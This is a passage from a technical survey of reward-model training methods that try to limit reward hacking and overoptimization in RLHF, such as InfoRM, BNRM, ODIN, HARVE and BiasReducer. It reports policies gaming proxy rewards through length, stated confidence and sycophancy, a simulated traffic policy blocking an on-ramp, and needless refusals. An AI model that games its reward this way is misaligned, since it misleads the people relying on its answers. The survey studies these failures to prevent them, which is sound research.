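|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

All three improved on the ordinary model, but BNRM's lead over the other two was less consistent elsewhere. With the newer Gemma 2 2B as the backbone and 400,000 training pairs, InfoRM scored 80.7% on RewardBench and BNRM 79.5%. Combining GRM with BNRM's head gave about the same accuracy as BNRM alone in most tests. BNRM's advantage over the ordinary model was largest with little data. On RewardBench, BNRM trained on 1,000 pairs matched an ordinary model trained on 20,000.

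These gains don't show that non-negative factors rank responses better, because Duan and colleagues also trained BNRM with a learning rate five times that of the other models and gave its head an extra layer. They did not test the same head and learning rate with negative weights allowed. Reducing $\eta$ to a tenth of its usual value left RewardBench accuracy at 72.7%, so the prior seems to contribute little to that result.

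BNRM also reduced the correlation between reward and length. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation was 0.488 for the ordinary model, 0.483 for the DPO version of GRM and 0.123 for BNRM. But BNRM still gave the worse response a higher reward in most of these pairs. Its accuracy was about 36%, compared with 33.6% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

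InfoRM did better than an ordinary reward model in a more direct test of a misleading cue. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to one response in each of 80% of their training pairs. In 70% of those pairs, they added it to the chosen response. Both models were 86.4% accurate on normal test pairs. Adding the sentence to the rejected responses lowered accuracy to 79.7% for the ordinary model and 84.0% for InfoRM. InfoRM therefore relied less on the cue even though it predicted the training labels, contrary to the apology calculation above. Li and colleagues stress that general compression can't guarantee this reduced reliance, because nothing in the objective identifies the unwanted cue. Their own method does identify it, so it belongs with methods aimed at one known bias.

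### Results under optimization

Of these three methods, InfoRM has the clearest evidence of reduced overoptimization. Miao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label preference pairs, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against proxies with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, gold reward fell late in training as proxy reward rose, whereas with InfoRM both rose throughout. Adding a KL penalty when training against the ordinary proxy helped at first, but stronger penalties reduced the final gold reward, and InfoRM did better than every penalty they tried.

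They repeated the comparison with human preference data and a 7-billion-parameter policy, using GPT-4 as the judge. On questions about helpfulness, the policy trained with InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model, tied 33.5% and lost 12.0%. Against a policy trained with a tuned KL penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. Its lead over a policy trained with an ensemble of reward models was smaller, at 43.1% to 23.8%.

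In these experiments, InfoRM ranked ordinary held-out pairs about as well as the standard model, although it was more accurate on two benchmarks from other sources. This counts against Gao et al.'s suspicion that equal performance on held-out preferences means equal robustness. Policy performance also depended on the amount of compression and was best with 128 entries in $s$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, which suggests that the penalty, and not just the new head, contributed to the improvement.

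Li and colleagues found no such benefit when they trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with InfoRM and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Average accuracy fell from 62.83% to 62.80% for one policy and from 55.68% to 55.34% for the other. These results show that gains in win rate don't necessarily carry over to other tasks, but they don't rule out better chat responses, because the benchmarks mostly measure abilities that preference training isn't meant to improve.

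The most direct evidence for BNRM is a best-of-n test. Duan and colleagues sampled up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which covers drift of up to 5 nats, and scored the selected responses with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. With Gemma 2 2B as the backbone, the ordinary model's proxy score rose the most, but the responses it selected received the lowest gold scores, while those BNRM selected received the highest. The gold model had also learned from Unified-Feedback data. BNRM already ranked held-out pairs from that source better, so part of its lead may come from better ranking at every level of optimization pressure.

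Duan and colleagues applied BNRM to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong open reward model, raising its RewardBench score from 93.1% to 93.6%. They then used the resulting reward model to train two 8-billion-parameter policies with reinforcement learning on 20,000 prompts. Their paper reports that average benchmark accuracy rose from 62.8% to 75.0% for Llama 3.1 Instruct and from 55.7% to 62.3% for an OpenRLHF model. However, the averages from before this training include a ninth benchmark, ProcessBench, on which both policies scored very low, and BNRM's averages leave it out. The table below uses the eight benchmarks common to all the results.

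| Policy | Before training | Trained with a Skywork reward model | Trained with BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 67.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 |
| OpenRLHF Llama 3 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 62.3 |

The gains are then 7.5 and 0.2 points. Four of the five rival reward models in the paper gave the OpenRLHF policy a higher average than BNRM did.

Two benchmarks account for 94% of the Llama policy's gain. The policy's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and from 66.5% to 83.3% on RACE, a reading test. It gained an average of 0.6 points on the other six benchmarks. Training on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to teach a model that many facts, so the policy may mainly have learned to answer in a form that the scoring program accepts.

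Two human experts also compared the trained Llama policy's responses with the original's on the same 50 prompts. One preferred the trained policy 26 times and the original 21 times. The other preferred the trained policy 25 times and the original 10 times. This suggests that training improved the policy, but the study did not include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, so it can't show how much BNRM contributed.

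### Detecting unfamiliar responses in the compressed space

A compressed representation can also help detect overoptimization during training. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify overoptimized responses, such as needless refusals and repetitive text. Most of these responses lay far from the reference policy's responses in InfoRM's compressed space. An ordinary reward model's hidden states showed no such clear pattern.

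In a later paper, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turn this distance into a penalty. Let $m$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the reference policy's responses in the compressed space. The Mahalanobis distance of a response with representation $s$ is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-m)}$$

The distance grows faster for movement in directions where the reference responses vary little. Penalizing large distances during reinforcement learning improved results over InfoRM alone. The method resembles the pessimistic reward from Zhu and colleagues, but it measures how unusual a response is for the reference policy rather than how well the preference pairs cover the response's features.

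The distance can also be used to detect overoptimization during training. If the representations follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary response would be at least this far out. Miao and colleagues flag responses for which this probability is below 1% and suggest monitoring the share of flagged responses. InfoRM's score depends only on $s$, so a policy must change $s$ to raise it. But the policy may be able to raise the score while keeping $s$ within the range of ordinary responses, in which case the penalty would have little effect and few responses would be flagged.

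### Limits on the gap between two scores

For a single preference pair, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, even if the responses are nearly identical. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, add a limit that depends on how similar the responses are. With $\Delta = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$, their method, PCRM, uses the loss

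$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(\Delta^*-\Delta), \qquad \Delta^* = \frac{\beta_1}{\mathrm{Sim}(y_c,y_r)+\beta_2} + \beta_3$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the similarity and the three $\beta$s are constants. The first term widens the gap and the second narrows it. They balance at $\Delta = \Delta^*/2$, so training aims for half the nominal limit.

Zhou and colleagues measure similarity either by comparing embeddings from a separate language model or by dividing the shorter response's length by the longer one's. With their best constants for the length ratio, the target gap is 2.5 points for two responses of equal length and 7.5 points if one is twice as long as the other. This could strengthen a bias towards length if annotators usually choose the longer response, because the loss allows larger rewards where the lengths differ most.

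PCRM had a small effect on ranking and a larger one under optimization, as the next table shows. The last two columns give the trained policy's win rate (%) against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.

| Limit on the gap | Dialogue, ranking accuracy | Summarization, ranking accuracy | Dialogue, win rate | Summarization, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.93 | 72.20 | 60.13 | 70.53 |
| Random | 54.13 | 71.70 | 59.75 | 50.53 |
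| Fixed | 54.40 | 71.70 | 60.71 | 52.21 |
| Length ratio | 55.87 | 72.50 | 62.30 | 71.87 |
| Embedding similarity | 56.53 | 72.60 | 62.61 | 72.52 |

Random and fixed limits reduced ranking accuracy in summarization by only half a point, but lowered the policy's win rate by 18 to 20 points. A limit alone is therefore not enough, and a badly chosen one can make the policy much worse with little effect on ranking accuracy. Limits based on similarity raised win rates by about one to two and a half points. The dialogue test had 805 prompts, so differences of this size could partly be due to chance.

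Zhou and colleagues did not compare policies at equal KL or track a gold reward, so PCRM may have helped only by shrinking the scores and weakening the optimization. The loss also limits the score gap only within training pairs and does not bound the score of a new response.

### Priors from a hand-written reward

A person who writes a reward by hand also provides evidence about what they want. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the written reward as an observation and asks which true rewards could have led someone to write it. Both are weighted sums of known features. Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights, $w$ the true ones, and $\phi(\tilde w)$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the setting the designer had in mind. The method assumes that

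$$P(\tilde w\mid w) \propto \exp\big(\kappa\,w^\top\phi(\tilde w)\big)$$

where $\kappa$ measures how reliably the designer chooses well. Bayes' rule then converts this into a posterior, a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose a designer gives one point per fact and none for apologies, but only considered a setting where apologies never occur. Every apology weight then explains the designer's choice equally well, so the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. If the prior allows anything from −1 to 1, a cautious system can score each response by the worst weight in that range. With the weight on facts fixed at 1, the good answer with four facts and one apology gets 3 points, and the response with six apologies gets −6. The unchanged posterior shows that the designer never considered apologies, which can't be seen from the written reward alone.

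This works only for features the designer has listed, and computing the probabilities requires working out the behaviour that many alternative rewards would produce. It also assumes that the written reward works well in its original setting. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop that assumption and use preferences to correct the written reward:

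$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $g$ a neural network that starts at zero. A large enough network can represent almost any correction, so this form excludes very little. The prior comes from the loss, which penalizes unnecessary corrections. Writing $g(\tau)$ for the total correction over a sequence of actions $\tau$, it is

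$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda_1\,\mathbb E_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_c)^2+g(\tau_r)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb E_{D^-}\big[g(\tau_c)^2\big]$$

$D^+$ contains the pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly, and the loss discourages any change to their scores. $D^-$ contains the pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly. For these, the loss discourages raising the preferred sequence's score but allows lowering the rejected one's. If the written reward gives 10 points to an exploit and 4 to the behaviour a person preferred, the correction will mostly lower the exploit's score. Raising the preferred sequence's score instead could reward any mediocre actions it contains. Both penalties fade over time, in case the written reward has other kinds of errors.

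They tested this method in four simulated environments known for reward hacking. In a traffic simulation, for example, the written reward was average speed, and the policy learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that no slower cars could join. The method repeatedly compares such behaviour with a reference policy's, using preferences simulated from the true reward. After two rounds of correction, the policies outperformed all the alternatives in three environments and matched the best one in the fourth.

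The ablations indicate that most of the improvement comes from the loss and the choice of comparisons. An earlier method also adds a learned correction to a written reward, but it uses an ordinary preference loss and different comparisons, and it performed much worse even with many preferences. Using the ordinary loss with the new comparisons reduced performance and made it less stable. Using the new loss in the earlier method also required more preferences to reach the same performance, except in the traffic simulation.

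Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also optimized policies against the corrected rewards for longer than they had during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, true reward stayed the same or improved. In the simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, it eventually fell.

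## Separating or deleting a known bias in the reward head

Sparse and compressed representations sometimes weaken a reward model's preference for long answers even when developers don't target length. Developers who already know which bias they want to remove can train a separate part of the reward model to absorb it and then discard that part, or they can find the bias in a trained reward head and subtract it. These methods usually reduce the targeted bias, but a policy that can no longer increase its reward by writing more may start to do so in another way, such as by sounding more certain.

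### A head to discard

ODIN, a 2024 method by Lichang Chen and colleagues, puts two linear heads on the same backbone. One produces a quality score $r_Q = w_Q^\top h$ and the other a length score $r_L = w_L^\top h$. Their sum $r = r_Q + r_L$ has to predict the annotators' choices:

$$\mathcal L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big) + \lambda_1\big(|\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell)\big) + \lambda_2\,|w_Q^\top w_L|$$

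Here $\ell$ is the length of the response and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. The third keeps the two weight vectors at right angles. Developers drop the length head before reinforcement learning, so the policy optimizes $r_Q$ alone. In the ODIN experiments, the quality score had almost no correlation with length, and the resulting policies did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model.

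The design has a drawback when correct answers are longer on average, because a score with no correlation to length can't fully track correctness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Bu and colleagues in which two-head separation lowered overall preference accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

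Zero correlation doesn't mean that the score ignores length, either. A score that peaks at 200 words and falls off equally on both sides has no correlation with length if lengths spread evenly around 200. DIR, the method that Li and colleagues proposed along with the "Yes, you are right." test described earlier, therefore penalizes any statistical dependence:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\, I(r;b)$$

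where $b$ is the unwanted attribute and the mutual information $I(r;b)$ measures how much the reward model's output reveals about it. Computing this quantity exactly is impractical, so training uses an estimate. Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, sycophancy and formatting. It reduced all three biases and improved the trained policies on a range of benchmarks. Like ODIN, it can only act on attributes that someone has thought to measure.

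### Editing a finished reward model

*HARVE* leaves the backbone alone and changes only the weight vector of the head. It starts from pairs that contain a good response and a rewritten version of about the same length with one deliberate fault, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. For each type of fault $k$, it takes the set $F_k$ of pairs in which the reward model preferred the faulty version, and averages the change in the hidden state:

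$$v_k = \frac{\sum_{i\in F_k}\big(h_i^{\text{faulty}}-h_i^{\text{good}}\big)}{\big\lVert\sum_{i\in F_k}\big(h_i^{\text{faulty}}-h_i^{\text{good}}\big)\big\rVert}$$

Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as these directions. The edited head is

$$w' = w - \alpha\,UU^\top w$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the head no longer responds to movement in any of the hacking directions. For all eight reward models, the best $\alpha$, chosen on a separate set of pairs, was between 1.10 and 2.50. Any value above 1 reverses the sign of the head's component along the hacking directions, so the edited model penalizes them. At 2.50, the reversed component is 1.5 times as large as the original.

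HARVE raised accuracy by 15 to 36 points on the three or four types of fault it targeted in each model. Fine-tuning on the same faulty pairs, mixed with general preference data, raised it by 2 to 17 points. On the other types, HARVE's effect on accuracy ranged from a 1.9-point loss to a 4.4-point gain. Seven of the eight models also improved on the hard part of RM-Bench, but not evenly across subjects. A 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model gained 33 points on chat and lost 7 on mathematics.

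*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes a closely related edit for length. It averages the difference between the hidden states of long and short responses to the same prompt, scales it to a unit vector $v$, and removes that direction from every hidden state. Since the head is linear,

$$w^\top\big(h-(v^\top h)v\big) = \big(w-(w^\top v)v\big)^\top h$$

so this is the same as a HARVE edit with one direction and $\alpha = 1$.

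Both methods require developers to decide in advance which bias to remove. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, prepare edits for seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, and choose among them for each new dataset. They first train a sparse encoder that gives each attribute $a$ its own coordinate $z_a$. Measured differences such as word counts, together with controlled rewrites, tie each coordinate to its attribute. The edit then uses the covariance between the coordinate and the hidden state:

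$$C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a), \qquad w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a$$

The score's covariance with the attribute is $w^\top C_a$. At $\lambda = 1$, multiplying the edited head by $C_a$ gives $w^\top C_a - w^\top C_a = 0$, so the edited score no longer covaries with the attribute on the data used to fit the edit. For each attribute, BiasReducer uses the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering ordinary preference accuracy by more than a set amount.

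For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes twice, once by how strongly the original score covaries with each attribute and once by how much each edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies up to four of the top edits. This step needs responses but no preference labels. Using 100 examples per subset led to the same choice as using the full data in 89% of trials.

BiasReducer raised accuracy, averaged over five reward models, from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. The better of two retraining methods reached 56.8% and 71.6%. On a third test, of human comparisons where style conflicts with the preferred answer, BiasReducer raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%, a large gain that still leaves the models at about the level of guessing.

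### What happens to the features that remain

We can see how removing one feature affects another in an example with four responses, whose length and stated confidence are measured relative to the average. The longer responses express less confidence, which is plausible because caveats add words.

| Response | Length | Confidence | Score | Score after removing length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long, hedged | 2 | −1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
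| Long, very hedged | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Short, very confident | −1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Very short, confident | −2 | 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on a set of features as the weights of the best linear approximation to its score. For these four responses, the average of length squared is 2.5, and so is the average of confidence squared. The average of length times confidence is −2. Length times score averages 1.5, and confidence times score averages −0.75. The two weights $g_1$ and $g_2$ therefore solve

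$$2.5\,g_1 - 2\,g_2 = 1.5, \qquad -2\,g_1 + 2.5\,g_2 = -0.75$$

which gives $g_1 = 1$ for length and $g_2 = 0.5$ for confidence. Subtracting $1 \times \text{length}$ from every score produces the last column. Repeating the calculation with those scores changes the right-hand sides to −1 and 1.25, and the solution is now $g_1 = 0$ and $g_2 = 0.5$. The projection has removed the reliance on length and left the reliance on confidence exactly as it was. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of features, on the data used to fit the correction.

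However, the ranking has changed completely. The original score put the very long, hedged answer first, and the corrected score puts the very short, confident one first, because the weight on length had masked the effect of the weight on confidence. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the four responses equal probability and $\beta$ is 10. Optimizing the original score then raises average length by 0.16 and lowers average confidence by 0.08, while optimizing the corrected score lowers length by 0.10 and raises confidence by 0.12.

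If the hidden state in this example stores length and confidence as separate entries with weights 1 and 0.5, removing the covariance with length, as BiasReducer does at $\lambda = 1$, instead changes the weights to 0.63 and 0.79. The score no longer covaries with length because the larger reward for confidence, which mostly goes to short answers, cancels the remaining reward for length. ODIN's conditions allow the same outcome. A quality head with weights 0.63 and 0.79 and a length head with weights 0.37 and −0.29 add up to the original head, are orthogonal, and leave the quality score uncorrelated with length. Discarding the length head would then leave a reward that favours confidence more than the original did.

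Real hidden states have thousands of entries, so the quality head could find a better solution. But the pressure could realistically lead it to reward confidence. For one type of fault, the HARVE benchmark pairs a legal or policy answer with a version that has its caveats removed. One of the eight reward models preferred the original answer in only 21% of these pairs, and another in 40%.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

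The strongest evidence that a policy can move from one bias to another comes from an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, $r_{\text{RM}}$, and subtracted a charge for length:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

Each setting used four random seeds. TriviaQA consists of open-ended factual questions, while MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Confidence is the average probability that the policy states for its TriviaQA answers.

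| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended. At its strongest setting, the policy also got far more of the open questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to their starting levels, so ordinary training on this reward model was not the cause. Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by saying that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

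The experiment supports only part of that explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with 0.15 of the increase coming from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the policy was earning more reward for confidence, and they did not count refusals. The results also varied between runs. At $\lambda = 8$, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 0.29 to 0.52, still below the interval of 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty.

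The strongest setting, $\lambda = 8$, also overcorrected for length. Training without a penalty had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, but $\lambda = 8$ pushed them 22 tokens below the original model's average, and the large drop in accuracy occurred at this setting. With $\lambda = 4$, length returned almost to the original average, and the accuracy interval, 0.47 to 0.57, overlaps the one for no penalty.

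The experiment suggests a risk for two-head reward models but doesn't test them. Its penalty, with a coefficient chosen by hand, adjusted the reward without changing the reward model. ODIN instead retrains the backbone and both heads on human preferences. Its quality head has to help explain those preferences, and nothing in its loss rewards brevity for its own sake. With a separate head for length, the quality head might learn to recognize correct answers better, or it might rely more on confidence, as in the four-response example. Finding out would require optimizing a policy against the quality head and measuring the confidence and factual accuracy of the policy's responses.

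Other penalties of this type have pushed policies toward different behaviours. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, a 2025 study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, applied such a penalty to three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was needlessly cautious refusals. A penalty might also push a policy toward agreeing with the user. Across 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the penalty experiment itself, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

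### Two published corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections that act on the reward model's scores or hidden states. One is the direction removal from *One Bias After Another*. The other is post-hoc reward calibration, a 2025 method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve to predict the score from length and subtracts the prediction. Lamparth's team sampled 64 responses per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and used each of five reward models to select the best one, with and without each correction.

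Across all responses to AlpacaEval's chat prompts, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The two measures can differ greatly because some questions call for longer answers than others. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt. After calibration, the four newer reward models' scores tended to be higher for shorter answers to chat prompts, while all five models' scores tended to be higher for longer answers on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K).

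The length-adjusted win rates in the table compare responses picked by the corrected model with those picked by the same model without the correction, so 50% means no difference. The last three columns give the percentage of picked GSM8K solutions that were correct.

| Reward model | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removal | GSM8K, uncorrected | GSM8K, calibration | GSM8K, direction removal |
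|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50.4 | 54.4 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B from *RewardBench 2* | 48.7 | 46.2 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 50.1 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 48.2 | 51.7 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 51.2 | 51.8 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 65.7 |

The calibration made two of the five reward models significantly worse on the chat prompts and two significantly better, while direction removal improved four. The exception, the Llama model from *RewardBench 2*, was the only one whose uncorrected scores favoured shorter answers to chat prompts, so there was no preference for length to remove.

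This is good evidence that deleting a direction from the head can help, with some reservations. Most of the gains are under two points, and on mathematics only the oldest reward model improved noticeably. Fein and Lamparth developed the method that did better and also wrote the paper comparing the two. They ran the calibration at one default strength for every reward model, although its designers leave that setting to the user. They did not measure whether either correction shifted the selected responses towards confidence or some other bias.

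### What audit data cannot reveal

Developers normally check a correction on audit data, a fixed set of responses that the optimized policy did not write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such data alone can always tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the score uses the original reward, the corrected reward, all the measured features and the true reward of every response in the set.

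Their proof describes responses by three normally distributed features, here called length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality. The learned reward adds up all three with equal weight, and the correction deletes length. If the features have covariance $\Sigma$ under the reference policy and a reward has weights $c$, then multiplying the normal density by $\exp(c^\top y/\beta)$ and completing the square shows that the best policy has the same covariance and the mean

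$$\frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}$$

Deleting a weight of 1 on length therefore changes average confidence by $-\Sigma_{12}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$. Each feature has variance 1, so these covariances are also correlations. The next table shows four possible reference policies with $\beta = 1$.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
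|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same audit data, the same two learned rewards and the same true reward, so any score computed from them must also be the same. Only the developer's starting policy differs. The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where the table has −0.5, which makes confidence fall instead of rise. Lamparth and colleagues define substitution more broadly than the name suggests, as any change in an untargeted spurious feature when true reward fails to improve, so their definition covers both cases.

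The theorem assumes single-turn responses, a fixed KL penalty and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. It also requires the audit data to come from a different distribution than the reference policy's responses. If the audit data come from the reference policy and $\beta$ is known, developers can reweight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and estimate the outcome without any training. The estimate is poor when the optimized policy favours responses that the reference policy almost never gives.

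The theorem only establishes that indistinguishable cases exist, so audit scores can still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

The choice of audit data can also change the correction itself when the reward is not linear. In another of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the reward curves upwards with length. A correction fitted on responses of average length subtracts a weight of 1.0 and lowers true reward by 0.10. A correction fitted on much shorter responses, where the curve slopes the other way, adds a weight of 1.4 and raises true reward by 0.14.

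Lamparth and colleagues prove that a more demanding evaluation is sufficient to distinguish the four outcomes. Developers optimize one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compare the two policies' average true reward and their averages on every spurious feature. This is sufficient because differences in these averages define the outcomes. In practice, the evaluation requires a trustworthy measure of true reward and a list of spurious features, and it can't detect a shift to something missing from the list. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing with two or more unrelated reference policies. If true reward falls, developers can also try weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves true reward, the full correction went too far, while a loss at every strength suggests that the correction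 removed something useful.

They then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough to show that it had successfully removed a bias. In five of them, including the two corrections in the best-of-n test, true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported a higher true reward for the optimized policy but did not track the other features closely enough to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 did not measure true reward under optimization. None of the 30 measured the optimized policy's confidence.

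### Corrections that improved the policy

A correction can be worth making even if it doesn't meet that standard. In the second row of the theorem's table, confidence rises but the policy is still better overall, so a developer could reasonably prefer it to the uncorrected one. Editing the head also takes little work. HARVE and BiasReducer leave the backbone unchanged, so developers can undo an edit or replace it when a new exploit appears.

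BiasReducer has some of the more encouraging results under reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trained two policies against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, with and without the edits. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the responses from 1 to 10 for quality, and for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, where lower is better.

| Policy | Reward | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
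|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The original reward made both policies wordier and more sycophantic. With the edited reward, sycophancy fell below its starting level in both, and responses stayed within 11 words of their original length. Quality was higher for Qwen and about the same for Llama. The edits therefore removed much of the padding without shortening answers as much as the strongest length penalty did. The ratings did not separately cover stated confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under that penalty.

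## Bounded scores and ensembles

Unlike HARVE, BiasReducer and ODIN, bounded scores and ensembles don't require developers to name the bias they want to remove. They are meant to keep a few extreme scores from steering the policy, whatever mistake produced those scores. A bound limits how high any score can go, and an ensemble can discount a high score that only one of its members gives.

### Scores that grow without limit

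Leike and colleagues suggested that reward models might need unusual inductive biases, and gave extrapolation as their example. Modern networks typically use piecewise-linear activation functions such as the ReLU. Far from the training data, the output of such a network changes linearly, so its estimated reward goes to plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs.

Let $s$ be the count of numbered steps in a response, and suppose that each of the first four steps adds half a point to the true reward and later steps add nothing. If no training response has more than four steps, a single ReLU unit, $r = \max(0,\,0.5s)$, fits the data perfectly. It then gives 10 points to a response with 20 steps and 100 points to one with 200, although the true reward of both is 2. A unit that levels off at 2 would fit the data equally well, so the difference in how the two units score longer responses comes entirely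 from the activation function.

The usual normalization of the hidden state limits a linear head's score, but the limit is very high. The score $w^\top h$ can't exceed the length of $w$ times the length of $h$. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of $w$ stays close to 1 during training. In the paper's 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reward model, the average length of $h$ was around 180, so scores could in principle reach 180 points in either direction. With $\beta = 0.1$, even a five-point lead multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{50}$.

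### When extreme errors are not rare enough

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. They find that whether a KL penalty can protect against extreme scores depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability that it exceeds $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$.

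If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, they prove, some policy can reach any average proxy reward at any KL budget above zero, however small. The policy behaves like the reference policy most of the time, but with a small probability $\alpha$ it gives a response that scores above some high threshold $t$. This raises the average proxy reward by roughly $\alpha t$. If the reference policy exceeds the threshold with probability $q$, the cost is

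$$\mathrm{KL} = \alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}$$

The table shows this cost for three policies that each gain at least 10 points. The chance of scoring above $x$ is $x^{-3}$ under the heavy tail and $e^{-x}$ under the light tail.

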